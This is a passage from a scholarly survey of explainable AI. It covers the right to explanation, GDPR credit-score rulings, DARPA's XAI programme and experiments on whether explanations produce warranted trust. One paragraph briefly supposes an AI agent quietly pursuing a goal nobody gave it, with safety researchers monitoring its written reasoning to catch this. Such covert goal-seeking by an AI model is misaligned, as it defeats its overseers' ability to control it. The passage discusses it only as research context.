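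Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concluded that their work addressed one of the most important aspects of AI worldwide. The count of 28 documents in the Harvard survey is weaker evidence than they suggest. The survey sorted documents under eight broad headings, and some of the 28 may have called for openness in general, such as publishing data sources, rather than for explanation methods such as SHAP.

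The same people also carried ideas from the lists into the technical field. Raja Chatila, a roboticist and one of the survey's twelve authors, had helped write the AI4People framework and had sat on the EU expert group. Two others worked for the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, whose five AI principles are the survey's main illustration. Under one of these, "transparent and explainable AI", users should get some understanding of a system's decisions through XAI techniques, adjusted to each audience's needs.

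Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote that XAI "does not suffice on its own" for responsible use. They treated fairness and privacy as separate problems with their own methods, though explanation could help with both. For instance, a lender's developers might use explanations to discover that their model was using postcodes as a proxy for race.

Four years later, Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, made the much stronger claim that explainability is the foundation for fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. Most earlier frameworks had treated it as one of several pillars of Responsible AI. Baker and Xiang support their claim by citing studies for each pillar in which researchers used explanation methods, for example to check a model for bias or to test how it handles unusual inputs.

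These studies show that explanation can help with each aim, but it is a foundation only if the other aims depend on it. An auditor can compare error rates to find that a lender's model wrongly refuses more women than men, without explaining any single refusal. Baker and Xiang describe methods that combine explanation with privacy protection so that neither suffers, which suggests that the two can conflict. Under the ACM's principles, accountability does not depend on explanation.

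### How closely the research joined up

Citation studies offer a rough test of whether explanation is the foundation of Responsible AI. If it were, researchers working on fairness and accountability would probably cite research about explanation heavily.

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied the main conference of the community that had begun with the FAT/ML workshops. They sorted its papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic, and a paper could have more than one. Fairness appeared in 69% of the papers, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Explainability was the most common topic within transparency.

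Laufer and colleagues also mapped citations between these papers and the works they cited or were cited by. Explainability formed a cluster of its own, with the LIME paper as its most cited work. This cluster was about as large as the one on fairness in machine learning but had weaker links to the rest of the map. Most research on accountability was in another cluster, with ethics and social science. Even there, they found many proposals for technical auditing tools and industry standards but very little on regulation or enforcement. In Bovens's terms, the research dealt with how an organisation might give an account but largely neglected who could impose consequences.

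Researchers on explanation seem to have read little law. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) gathered 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. When computer scientists in this collection cited legal scholarship, 44.4% of the citations went to one article, *Accountable Algorithms*, and the next two most cited received 7.4% each. The percentages would fit a total of just 54 citations, although the database Jacovi used has gaps and may have mislabelled some legal work. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair, and proposes other technical ways to verify fairness.

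The term "Responsible AI" reached business before it reached academic research. The consultancies PwC and Accenture had already published "responsible AI" frameworks when Jobin and colleagues made their list. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, found 380 academic articles that used the term. Apart from an isolated mention in 2015, these articles began to appear in 2019 and multiplied from 2021. Microsoft was the only company among the institutions that produced the most articles.

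Zhang's team also analysed 17,799 AI articles published since 2015 on any of the aims usually grouped under Responsible AI. Most were about privacy and security, and only a few were about explainability, transparency or trustworthiness. This is partly because searching for "security" and "reliability" also returns a lot of ordinary research on encryption and computer networks. Still, explainability seems to have been much more prominent in the principles than in the research published under the same headings.

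### The demand reaches AI safety

Researchers in AI safety, who mostly study how to keep powerful AI systems from behaving in dangerous or unintended ways, also came to want explanations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers from this field with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences, one of which is FAccT. Lack of explainability was a prominent concern in both sets of papers.

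The ethics papers dealt with people subject to automated decisions, who may get no explanation, an unsuitable one, or one they cannot act on. Safety researchers wanted to understand, monitor and control the systems. Their main approach is mechanistic interpretability, in which they try to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. Another is to read the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, hoping to notice any plan to do something its developers would not want.

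Suppose a lender replaced its scoring model with an AI agent that handled applications from start to finish. An AI ethics researcher would ask whether a refused applicant could learn the reason and act on it. A safety researcher would be more likely to ask whether the agent had learned to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and whether the lender's engineers would notice. The engineers could answer the safety researcher's question completely without the applicant understanding the answer or learning anything about her refusal. Consistent with this difference, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found "recourse" almost exclusively in the ethics papers and most mechanistic interpretability methods only in the safety papers.

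Both fields use counterfactuals and other post-hoc methods, and researchers in both want explanations that give users warranted trust. But they rarely discuss each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and 95.4% of the papers scored low on both. When they checked 272 of the ratings themselves, they agreed substantially with the model, but only after revising some of their own judgements. The percentage may also overstate the division, because a paper on a new way to compute counterfactuals would count as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss AI safety.

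Among the few papers that engaged with the other field, 36% to 41%, depending on the group, discussed a category of harms that includes inaccessible automated decisions, compared with 27% of the rest. But only 3% to 10% proposed methods for transparency or explanation, compared with 19% of the rest. Most of these groups are small and the individual differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a shared concern had not yet led to much shared work on methods.

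### New wording since 2024

The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, partly in response to AI systems that generate text and images. It kept the heading "transparency and explainability" but rearranged the content under it.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Enable those affected to understand the outcome | Enable those affected to understand the output, through plain information on data sources, factors, processes or logic, "where feasible and useful" |
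| Challenge | Enable those adversely affected to challenge the outcome, using plain information on the factors and logic | Provide information that enables those adversely affected to challenge the output |

The 2024 version covers more than the 2019 version because it adds the sources of the data, but it is also easier to satisfy. Under the 2019 version, a person who wanted to challenge a decision was supposed to get its factors and logic, subject only to the general proviso about context and the state of the art. Under the 2024 version, she is supposed to get information that enables a challenge, but there is no requirement for what it must contain. The factors and logic are now supposed to be provided only where feasible and useful.

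Google's 2018 AI principles included a commitment to be "accountable to people" by designing systems that offered "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". In February 2025, Google replaced these principles with a shorter set under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new text mentions human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms, but not explanations or appeal. Most press coverage focused on the removal of Google's earlier pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Google has continued to research interpretability, but it has withdrawn its public commitment to offer explanations and appeal to the people its systems affect.

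In the United States, both parties at first supported some version of the principle. In a December 2020 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to make the workings and results of their AI sufficiently understandable to experts, users and others, as appropriate. President Biden's White House made "notice and explanation" one of the five principles in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and in 2024 his budget office encouraged agencies to explain adverse decisions made with AI.

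On returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI but not his own 2020 order. That April his budget office issued new rules for agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI. The rules require testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and consultation with users and the public. They do not list explanation separately. Like the OECD, the administration kept the opportunity to challenge a decision while asking for less explanation of it. People who appeal without knowing the reasons for a decision have to guess which facts to dispute.

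The administration did want explanations for AI used in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 noted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a certain output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in these areas. The plan recommended a DARPA-led research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack.

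## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Most lists of AI principles call for explanation without saying why anybody is owed one. Much of the research leaves this out too. Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* (2022) that researchers mainly ask what explanations are and how to build them into AI systems, and much less often whether people should have a right to them.

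Explaining decisions might improve them, but some philosophers and lawyers think people are entitled to reasons even when it doesn't. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its model correctly predicts that she would not repay the loan. Explaining the refusal would not change it, and would cost the lender money. On this view the lender still owes her an explanation, because it has power over something important in her life and she has to live by its rules.

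### The ability to speak up for oneself

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the most detailed case for this view in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). One of her examples is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C., used to rate schoolteachers and decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues were among those dismissed, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

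Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what powerful people may do at their own discretion. Such a limit counts as a right only if it protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and imposes only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent your interests to the people who make decisions about you and to pursue your goals under their rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected afterwards.

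This interest carries most weight in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and whose staff have much more power and knowledge than they do. These include courts and welfare offices, but also many private institutions, because few people can do without credit or a job. The problem is older than AI, and Vredenburgh opens with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is charged with. He cannot appeal, and he could not have avoided punishment by behaving differently. Even if such a court happened to convict only people who deserved it, it would be illegitimate, because nobody had a chance to obey its rules.

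Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for thinking it a good one. A causal explanation states what people generally have to do to achieve the result that the rule rewards. For the loan applicant, this would be an account of what makes people likely to repay. The counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues propose instead describe which inputs would have changed the model's score. A causal explanation gives people less reason to game the system, because it encourages them to become better borrowers rather than merely look like them. It is also harder for the lender to provide, because a model that has learned only correlations contains no account of what makes people repay. Vredenburgh accepts that someone would have to do social science to find out.

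Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations of decisions about them, though a critic might say that some evidence of unfairness is enough and is easier to provide. Kyle Behm, for example, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this small piece of evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that her credit score cost her a job probably does not know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or how weak the grounds for this are. She needs to know the employers' reason for using the score before she can see that the reason is a bad one.

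The difficulty of providing useful explanations is a more serious problem. An explanation simple enough to follow may be too inaccurate to be useful, while an accurate one may help only people who can afford an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person's level of knowledge would heavily burden decision-makers. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help apply them to a particular case. Her example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which assumed that people earned their yearly income in equal amounts each fortnight and so sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct errors without a detailed account of their own notice.

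The free experts would do what caseworkers already do in many welfare systems. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people were refused for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing.

When a model is too complex for even a rough description to be accurate, Vredenburgh accepts rough explanations if the decision hands out benefits. If the decision involves serious harms or things people are entitled to, the right she defends would forbid models that leave people unable to learn how to meet the rules. She also concedes that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a decision unless there is an appeals process, and that society should sometimes make good opportunities less scarce instead of giving people better advice on how to compete for them.

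Other philosophers doubt that her argument supports a general right to an explanation. Cordasco and co-authors point out that an explanation helps people defend themselves only if it is true and they can check it. In some decisions, such as choosing someone for a new kind of job, the decision-maker has to work out what matters while comparing the candidates. A decision-maker who must give reasons that others can check may then choose worse. They still think legality, fairness or trust can require a full explanation in particular cases. Their objection is weaker in lending, where American companies have had to give specific reasons since the 1970s.

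Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that it may be impossible to get the kind of explanation people want from an automated system, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh's proposal avoids part of Taylor's objection because the reasons for a rule come from the people who adopted it, though their only reason may be that the model predicted well.

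### Reasons that citizens could accept

Jocelyn Maclure, a political philosopher, argued for a similar duty in 2021 on the basis of public reason, an idea associated with John Rawls. It holds that because citizens of a free society disagree about religion and how to live, people who exercise public power over them should justify it with reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. Maclure concluded that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. This duty would apply even to a refused applicant who did not intend to appeal or reapply, a case to which Vredenburgh's argument applies less easily.

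A common objection is that human minds are black boxes too. Loan officers often do not know the real reason they refused someone, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give afterwards are unreliable. Maclure replied that this objection compares a model with an isolated brain, whereas human decision-makers usually work in institutions that make up for their limitations, for instance by requiring written reasons, discussion with colleagues and appeals.

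Another reply, from *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, is that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it. A loan officer who tells an applicant that she refuses everyone with a missed payment is under some pressure to refuse the next such applicant too. A SHAP chart explaining a model's decision does not constrain the model's later decisions.

Da Silva (2023) defends the use of unexplainable AI in medicine against Maclure, arguing that rigorous performance testing, with public bodies evaluating the results, can meet the standards of public reason without any strong requirement to explain. This argument is more convincing for medicine than for lending. A patient and her doctor both want the treatment to work, so good test results do much to justify it to her. A lender may profit from a model that is accurate on average but wrong about certain applicants, and those applicants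 could reasonably want a justification beyond its average accuracy.

### Judging the rule, and when to ask

Selbst and Barocas see a reason for explanations beyond respecting people and giving them something to act on. An explanation shows people the basis for a decision, so they can judge whether it was proper. An applicant who learns that the lender takes off points for applying on a Tuesday can object to the rule itself, even if the lender applied it correctly. But Selbst and Barocas warn that people usually make this judgement by intuition, so they may reject a strange pattern that is real or accept a plausible one that is unfair.

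Experiments suggest that people judge automated decisions in this way. In the studies behind *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), participants read about automated decisions, such as loan approvals, accompanied by different styles of explanation. They complained about arbitrary factors, being judged by generalisations, and a loss of dignity, none of which depends on whether the decision was accurate.

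If everyone affected by a decision were always owed reasons, people would have time for little else. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced ones usually do not, since they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. They describe three conditions under which society expects an explanation:

1. The decision affects someone other than the person who made it. An investor who loses her own money need not reveal her strategy, but one who loses a client's money may have to.
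2. It would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, usually because someone could then put it right or pay compensation. A casino has no reason to ask a winning gambler why he placed his bet, because it can't recover the money and the situation will not repeat itself.
3. There is some reason to suspect a mistake. A surgeon may have put off an operation because of the phase of the moon, a lender may have treated two apparently identical people differently, or a company's directors may be in a position to profit at the shareholders' expense.

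These conditions are matters of degree, and no single one is decisive. People may demand an explanation on slight suspicion if the injury is serious and easy to remedy, and strong suspicion can be enough even when the harm is minor. American courts apply similar tests. A person who sues generally has to show an injury that the court could remedy and produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side must explain itself.

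The refused loan applicant is clearly affected by the decision, and she could have a mistaken record corrected. But she may have no grounds to suspect a mistake until she sees the lender's reasons. Congress avoided this problem in 1976 by requiring lenders to give reasons to any refused applicant who asks. By contrast, American discrimination law usually does not require employers to explain a rejection until there is evidence of bias, such as a hiring pattern that excludes one group. Vredenburgh defends the difference, arguing that a single refusal of credit generally matters more than one employer's rejection.

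Despite their differences, she and Doshi-Velez's group both tie explanation to what people can do with it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that nothing justifies the cost of an explanation if there is no recourse for the harm. Maclure's argument suggests instead that if people are owed reasons as citizens, the lack of an appeal is a second wrong done to them and doesn't excuse withholding the reasons.

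### What the GDPR says

In the European Union, this debate became a dispute over the wording of four parts of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

| Provision | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations that obtain someone's data must tell her if they make fully automated decisions, and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
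| Article 15 | She can ask for the same information at any time |
| Article 22 | She has a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or she explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision |
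| Recital 71 | The safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not create a right by itself.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman drew attention to these provisions in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016). They asked what "meaningful information" would have to include, and suggested that any adequate explanation must at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. For instance, the explanation should show whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority.

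Later that year Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no such right. Lawmakers had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects data, before it has made any decision, so the information they require can only describe the system in general. They argued that Article 15 should have the same meaning because it uses the same words. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues still held that there was no legally binding right, but proposed counterfactual explanations that companies could offer anyway.

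Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that the wording of Articles 13 to 15 was enough to entitle people to an explanation. They argued that information about the logic is meaningful only if the person who receives it can make sense of it, so it must at least allow her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They cared less about whether this was called a "right to explanation".

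National courts disagreed on how much people should be told. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes an Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling that a company had to disclose only the weights its system gives to each factor across all cases, not the reasons for an individual result. An adviser to the EU's highest court thought people should get both.

### Two cases about credit scores

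The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. A bank refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency for the logic behind the score. SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The National Law Review reports that SCHUFA also argued it had made no decision, since the bank was free to lend or refuse.

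The court disagreed. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They held that an agency makes an automated decision whenever it calculates a score that someone else "draws strongly" on to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency that understood the score would owe the applicant nothing, and the bank would have to explain a score it did not understand. The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people do not have to invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out.

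The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided what people must be told. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the score it sent her was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

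An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency gave CK no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When she challenged the city's refusal, another court appointed an expert, who said she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers counted the same. The expert said the agency should also supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

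According to the Court of Justice's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), however, CK was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she could see which of her data it had used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An algorithm alone would not be enough, because it would not be concise or intelligible.

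The lender in the earlier example would therefore have to tell the applicant that it used her income and her missed payment, and explain how each affected her score. It could add that an income of £28,000 would have been enough. It would not normally have to send her its formula or source code.

A company that believes an answer would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally refused access in such cases was contrary to the GDPR. Review by the authority or a court also partly answers the concern that CK could not verify what the agency told her, because an official with access to the protected information can check it even though she still can't. The authority's staff have a legal duty to keep that information confidential.

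On the main point, the court's reading is close to that of Selbst and Powles. A binding article gives people a right to an explanation of the decision about them. This goes against the view of Wachter and her colleagues, though the court's suggestion about different data closely resembles their counterfactuals. The right still covers only significant decisions that are fully automated, and SCHUFA leaves unclear how much a score must influence a human decision before that decision counts as fully automated. Separate explanation rules in the AI Act and in consumer credit law cover some decisions in which a human plays a larger part.

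### A description or a justification

Even a perfect description of how a model reached its result may not be what people are owed. For example, a bank might tell a 55-year-old that it would have approved his application if he had been 50 or younger. Even if the explanation is accurate and easy to understand, he cannot become younger, and the explanation gives him no reason to think the refusal was right.

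Górski, from whom this example is adapted, argues that the law should require a justification instead. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A judge has to state the facts, the relevant law and the argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe the mental process that led to her decision. She may consult an expert witness, but cannot just announce that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should meet the same standard. He calls a purely technical explanation a "regulatory fiction", because it lets the company comply with the rule without giving the consumer anything they could use to contest the decision.

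In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) draw on the philosophy of action to reach a similar conclusion, that the right that matters is a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They imagine a man who gives blood only because he wants a free test for an infection he may have. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he put other patients at risk and could have gone to his doctor. In their view, methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to reveal a model's motivating reasons but cannot do so. A patient who asks why an algorithm placed him low on the waiting list for a kidney should instead be told about medical need, the chance of success and fairness between patients.

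Vredenburgh would accept much of this, because her normative explanation already justifies the rule. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue that people cannot contest a decision unless they know both its rationale and how the system works. It is harder to say whether a justification can entirely replace a description of how the system works.

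A strong objection to replacing it is that a lender could defend a refusal by pointing to the missed payment, a respectable reason, when the model had really relied on the applicant's postcode. Babic and colleagues answer that appeal courts review the reasons a judge gives without asking what truly moved her. But they concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, and courts regularly examine the real reasons for a decision in discrimination cases, as the rule on pretexts in *McDonnell Douglas* shows. Similarly, the bank's statement about the 55-year-old's age does not justify the refusal, but it might be his best evidence for a complaint of age discrimination.

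The risk of invented reasons grows if language models write the justifications. Górski is working towards a system in which a model would write them from the details of a case and the output of technical explanation methods. Because language models can state false things convincingly, he proposes to constrain them with logical rules written by experts. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* warns that these explanations may be persuasive without reflecting how the decision was made, and recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions based on structured data, such as income and payment records.

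European practice already combines the two demands to some extent. The Court of Justice requires an account of what the company "actually applied", which rules out a justification that has nothing to do with the model. Górski also cites European data protection guidelines under which companies should explain why they consider each category of data relevant. A lender that followed both would have to tell the applicant that her missed payment lowered her score and why it thinks missed payments predict default. She could then ask an ombudsman whether the lender's reason was good enough, even if the record of the missed payment was correct.

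## The view that explanation earns trust, and the experiments that test it

A loan officer needs reasons before a refused applicant does, when deciding whether to accept the model's score. Many engineers, companies and military planners want explanations mainly for people like the loan officer. They argue that people will not use a system they cannot understand, or will supervise it badly if their employer makes them use it.

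An officer who sees only a score of 46% can't tell whether it is based on sound data or on a mistyped income. The officer can either accept every score or rely on instinct. An explanation would show that the score depends heavily on an income of £24,000, which the officer could compare with a payslip. *XAI* (2022), a U.S. Department of Defense web page about its research, similarly warns that autonomous systems will be less effective as long as they cannot explain their decisions to the people who use them.

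In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) cite several studies that found people resist handing decisions to software. They also note that people can be supportive of a model if they are free to change its predictions. Some of this resistance may therefore come from wanting control, which an explanation does not provide.

### DARPA's programme

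DARPA based its explainable AI programme on the argument that explanation earns trust. The programme began in May 2017 and was planned to run for four years. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines an explainable system as one whose users can learn why it reached a result, where it is strong or weak, and how it will behave in future.

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that searches huge collections of images and video. The software raises many false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue. The other is an operator of autonomous vehicles, who has to decide which tasks to leave to the vehicles.

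Gunning and Aha wrote that the most accurate models were often the hardest to explain. DARPA funded several approaches to this problem. Some teams modified neural networks so that their internal features corresponded to ideas people recognise. Others built models with a clearer structure from the start, or experimented on a black-box model from the outside, as LIME does.

Eleven teams from universities and companies built the systems. Raytheon BBN worked on software that would answer questions about pictures and explain the answers, for example that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts to see how they affected a network's output, then turned the results into a short narrative. A team at Rutgers University explained a model's classifications by selecting the examples that would best teach a person how the model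 decided.

A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), worked on the psychology. It set out how an explanation was supposed to help:

1. The user receives an explanation along with the system's recommendation.
2. The explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works and where it fails.
3. With a better mental model, the user performs the task better.
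4. The user's initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust, which is another name for warranted trust, and the user relies on the system at the right times.

Researchers could test each step separately by asking users whether an explanation satisfied them, quizzing them on what the system would do next, and measuring how well they did the task. The Naval Research Laboratory, which ran the evaluations, planned to compare users who had full explanations, partial explanations or none. Another group would use a standard system that could not produce explanations. Researchers needed this group to tell whether DARPA's new models, without explanations, were worse than ordinary ones.

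As the programme ended in 2021, its manager, Matt Turek, summarised the results in a set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through online platforms. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved their performance only if the task was difficult enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. He also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

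The argument about trust depends most on that last result, but several experiments outside the programme found the opposite. Turek's summary is weak evidence against those experiments because it gives no effect sizes and cites a 2019 report on the first round of evaluations.

Some of the programme's clearest successes did not depend on users' trust. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier used the right parts of a picture. This raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. In a study of the Rutgers method, radiologists examining scans for a collapsed lung could predict the algorithm's output better than they could identify the condition. This is good evidence for the second step in IHMC's account, but being able to predict an algorithm's output does not tell a radiologist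 whether it is right.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), from the Charles River team, concluded that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation. DARPA had hoped to give future developers a range of general techniques to choose from. If Druce and colleagues are right, developers will still have to retest each technique for every new use.

### Why companies took up the argument

Mueller and colleagues, who worked on the psychology for DARPA, also describe a commercial version of the argument. A manager who uses a simple statistical model can understand it, persuade executives to approve it, and defend its results to shareholders and regulators. With a deep neural network, the manager can no longer do this. Mueller and colleagues accept that explanation is partly about persuasion, but they think people should be persuaded because they understand how the system works, what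 mistakes it can make and what safety measures are in place.

Companies that sell AI have another reason to explain their models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that managers have sometimes refused to use black-box models because of claims that the models were unfair. A vendor that can explain its model may persuade such managers to use it.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes of explanation: encouraging acceptance and adoption; justifying particular decisions, for instance to keep customers satisfied; revealing faulty reasoning; improving models; and helping everyone involved to learn. A company may want all five, but an explanation that serves one can defeat another. For example, an explanation that makes staff comfortable with a bad model helps adoption but hides the fault. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor might follow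 flawed advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes, even though the model works quite differently from what the explanation suggests.

### Trust and warranted trust

Any increase in trust is a success for a company that mainly wants people to use its product, but trust is useful to a supervisor only if it is warranted. For example, a loan officer who trusts a bad model is worse off than one who ignores it.

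Researchers also separate trust from reliance. Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence in a system, and reliance as practical dependence on it, which doesn't require understanding. An officer may distrust a model and still follow it because disagreeing means extra paperwork. Surveys can therefore mislead researchers about what people do. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies and grouped the ways researchers had measured explainability into six categories. Researchers who ask whether people liked an explanation may reach a different conclusion from those who count people's mistakes.

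A simple formula shows why it matters which recommendations people accept. If there are only two possible decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan, the share of cases a person gets right is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of the model's recommendations that are right, a is the share of right recommendations the person accepts, and b is the share of wrong ones the person accepts.

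Suppose the lender's model is right 80% of the time, and the officer accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. The officer then decides correctly in 80% of cases. Now the lender adds explanations, and the officer accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. The officer trusts the model more but still decides correctly in 80% of cases, because he rejects fewer right recommendations but accepts more wrong ones. To produce warranted trust, the explanations would have to make the officer accept more right recommendations without accepting more wrong ones, or accept fewer wrong ones without accepting fewer right ones. If the officer accepted 95% of the right recommendations and only 40% of the wrong ones, 88% of the decisions would be correct.

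### People who understood the model but missed its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people make better use of a model they can read. Across four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, a simple formula that added up an amount for each feature of the apartment. The first experiment had 1,250 participants and two versions of the model, one using two features (bathrooms and floor area) and the other using eight. For each version, one group saw the formula and another saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. Both versions gave almost the same predictions for the apartments in the test, so any difference in behaviour among the first four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

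People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model well enough to guess its predictions much better than the others could. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that this difference accounted for about 13% of the variation between participants. But people who saw the formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box, although they would have done better to follow them on ordinary apartments.

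The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could read the formula could see where the error came from, yet they corrected it less than those with a black box. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation by the same kind of calculation. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, found the effect again, at about 3%.

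The later experiments suggest that people had too much to read. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People without the note may have been too occupied with the formula to notice the extra bathrooms.

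The participants were ordinary people estimating prices for a small fee. A loan officer who used the same scorecard every day would probably find it less distracting. Still, the experiments show that people can understand a model better without making better decisions with it, so the third step in IHMC's account does not follow automatically from the second.

### Explanations that made wrong advice more convincing

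In 2021 Gagan Bansal and his colleagues studied tasks on which people and an AI system were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to catch the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Those helped by the AI saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation, such as a review with the important words highlighted.

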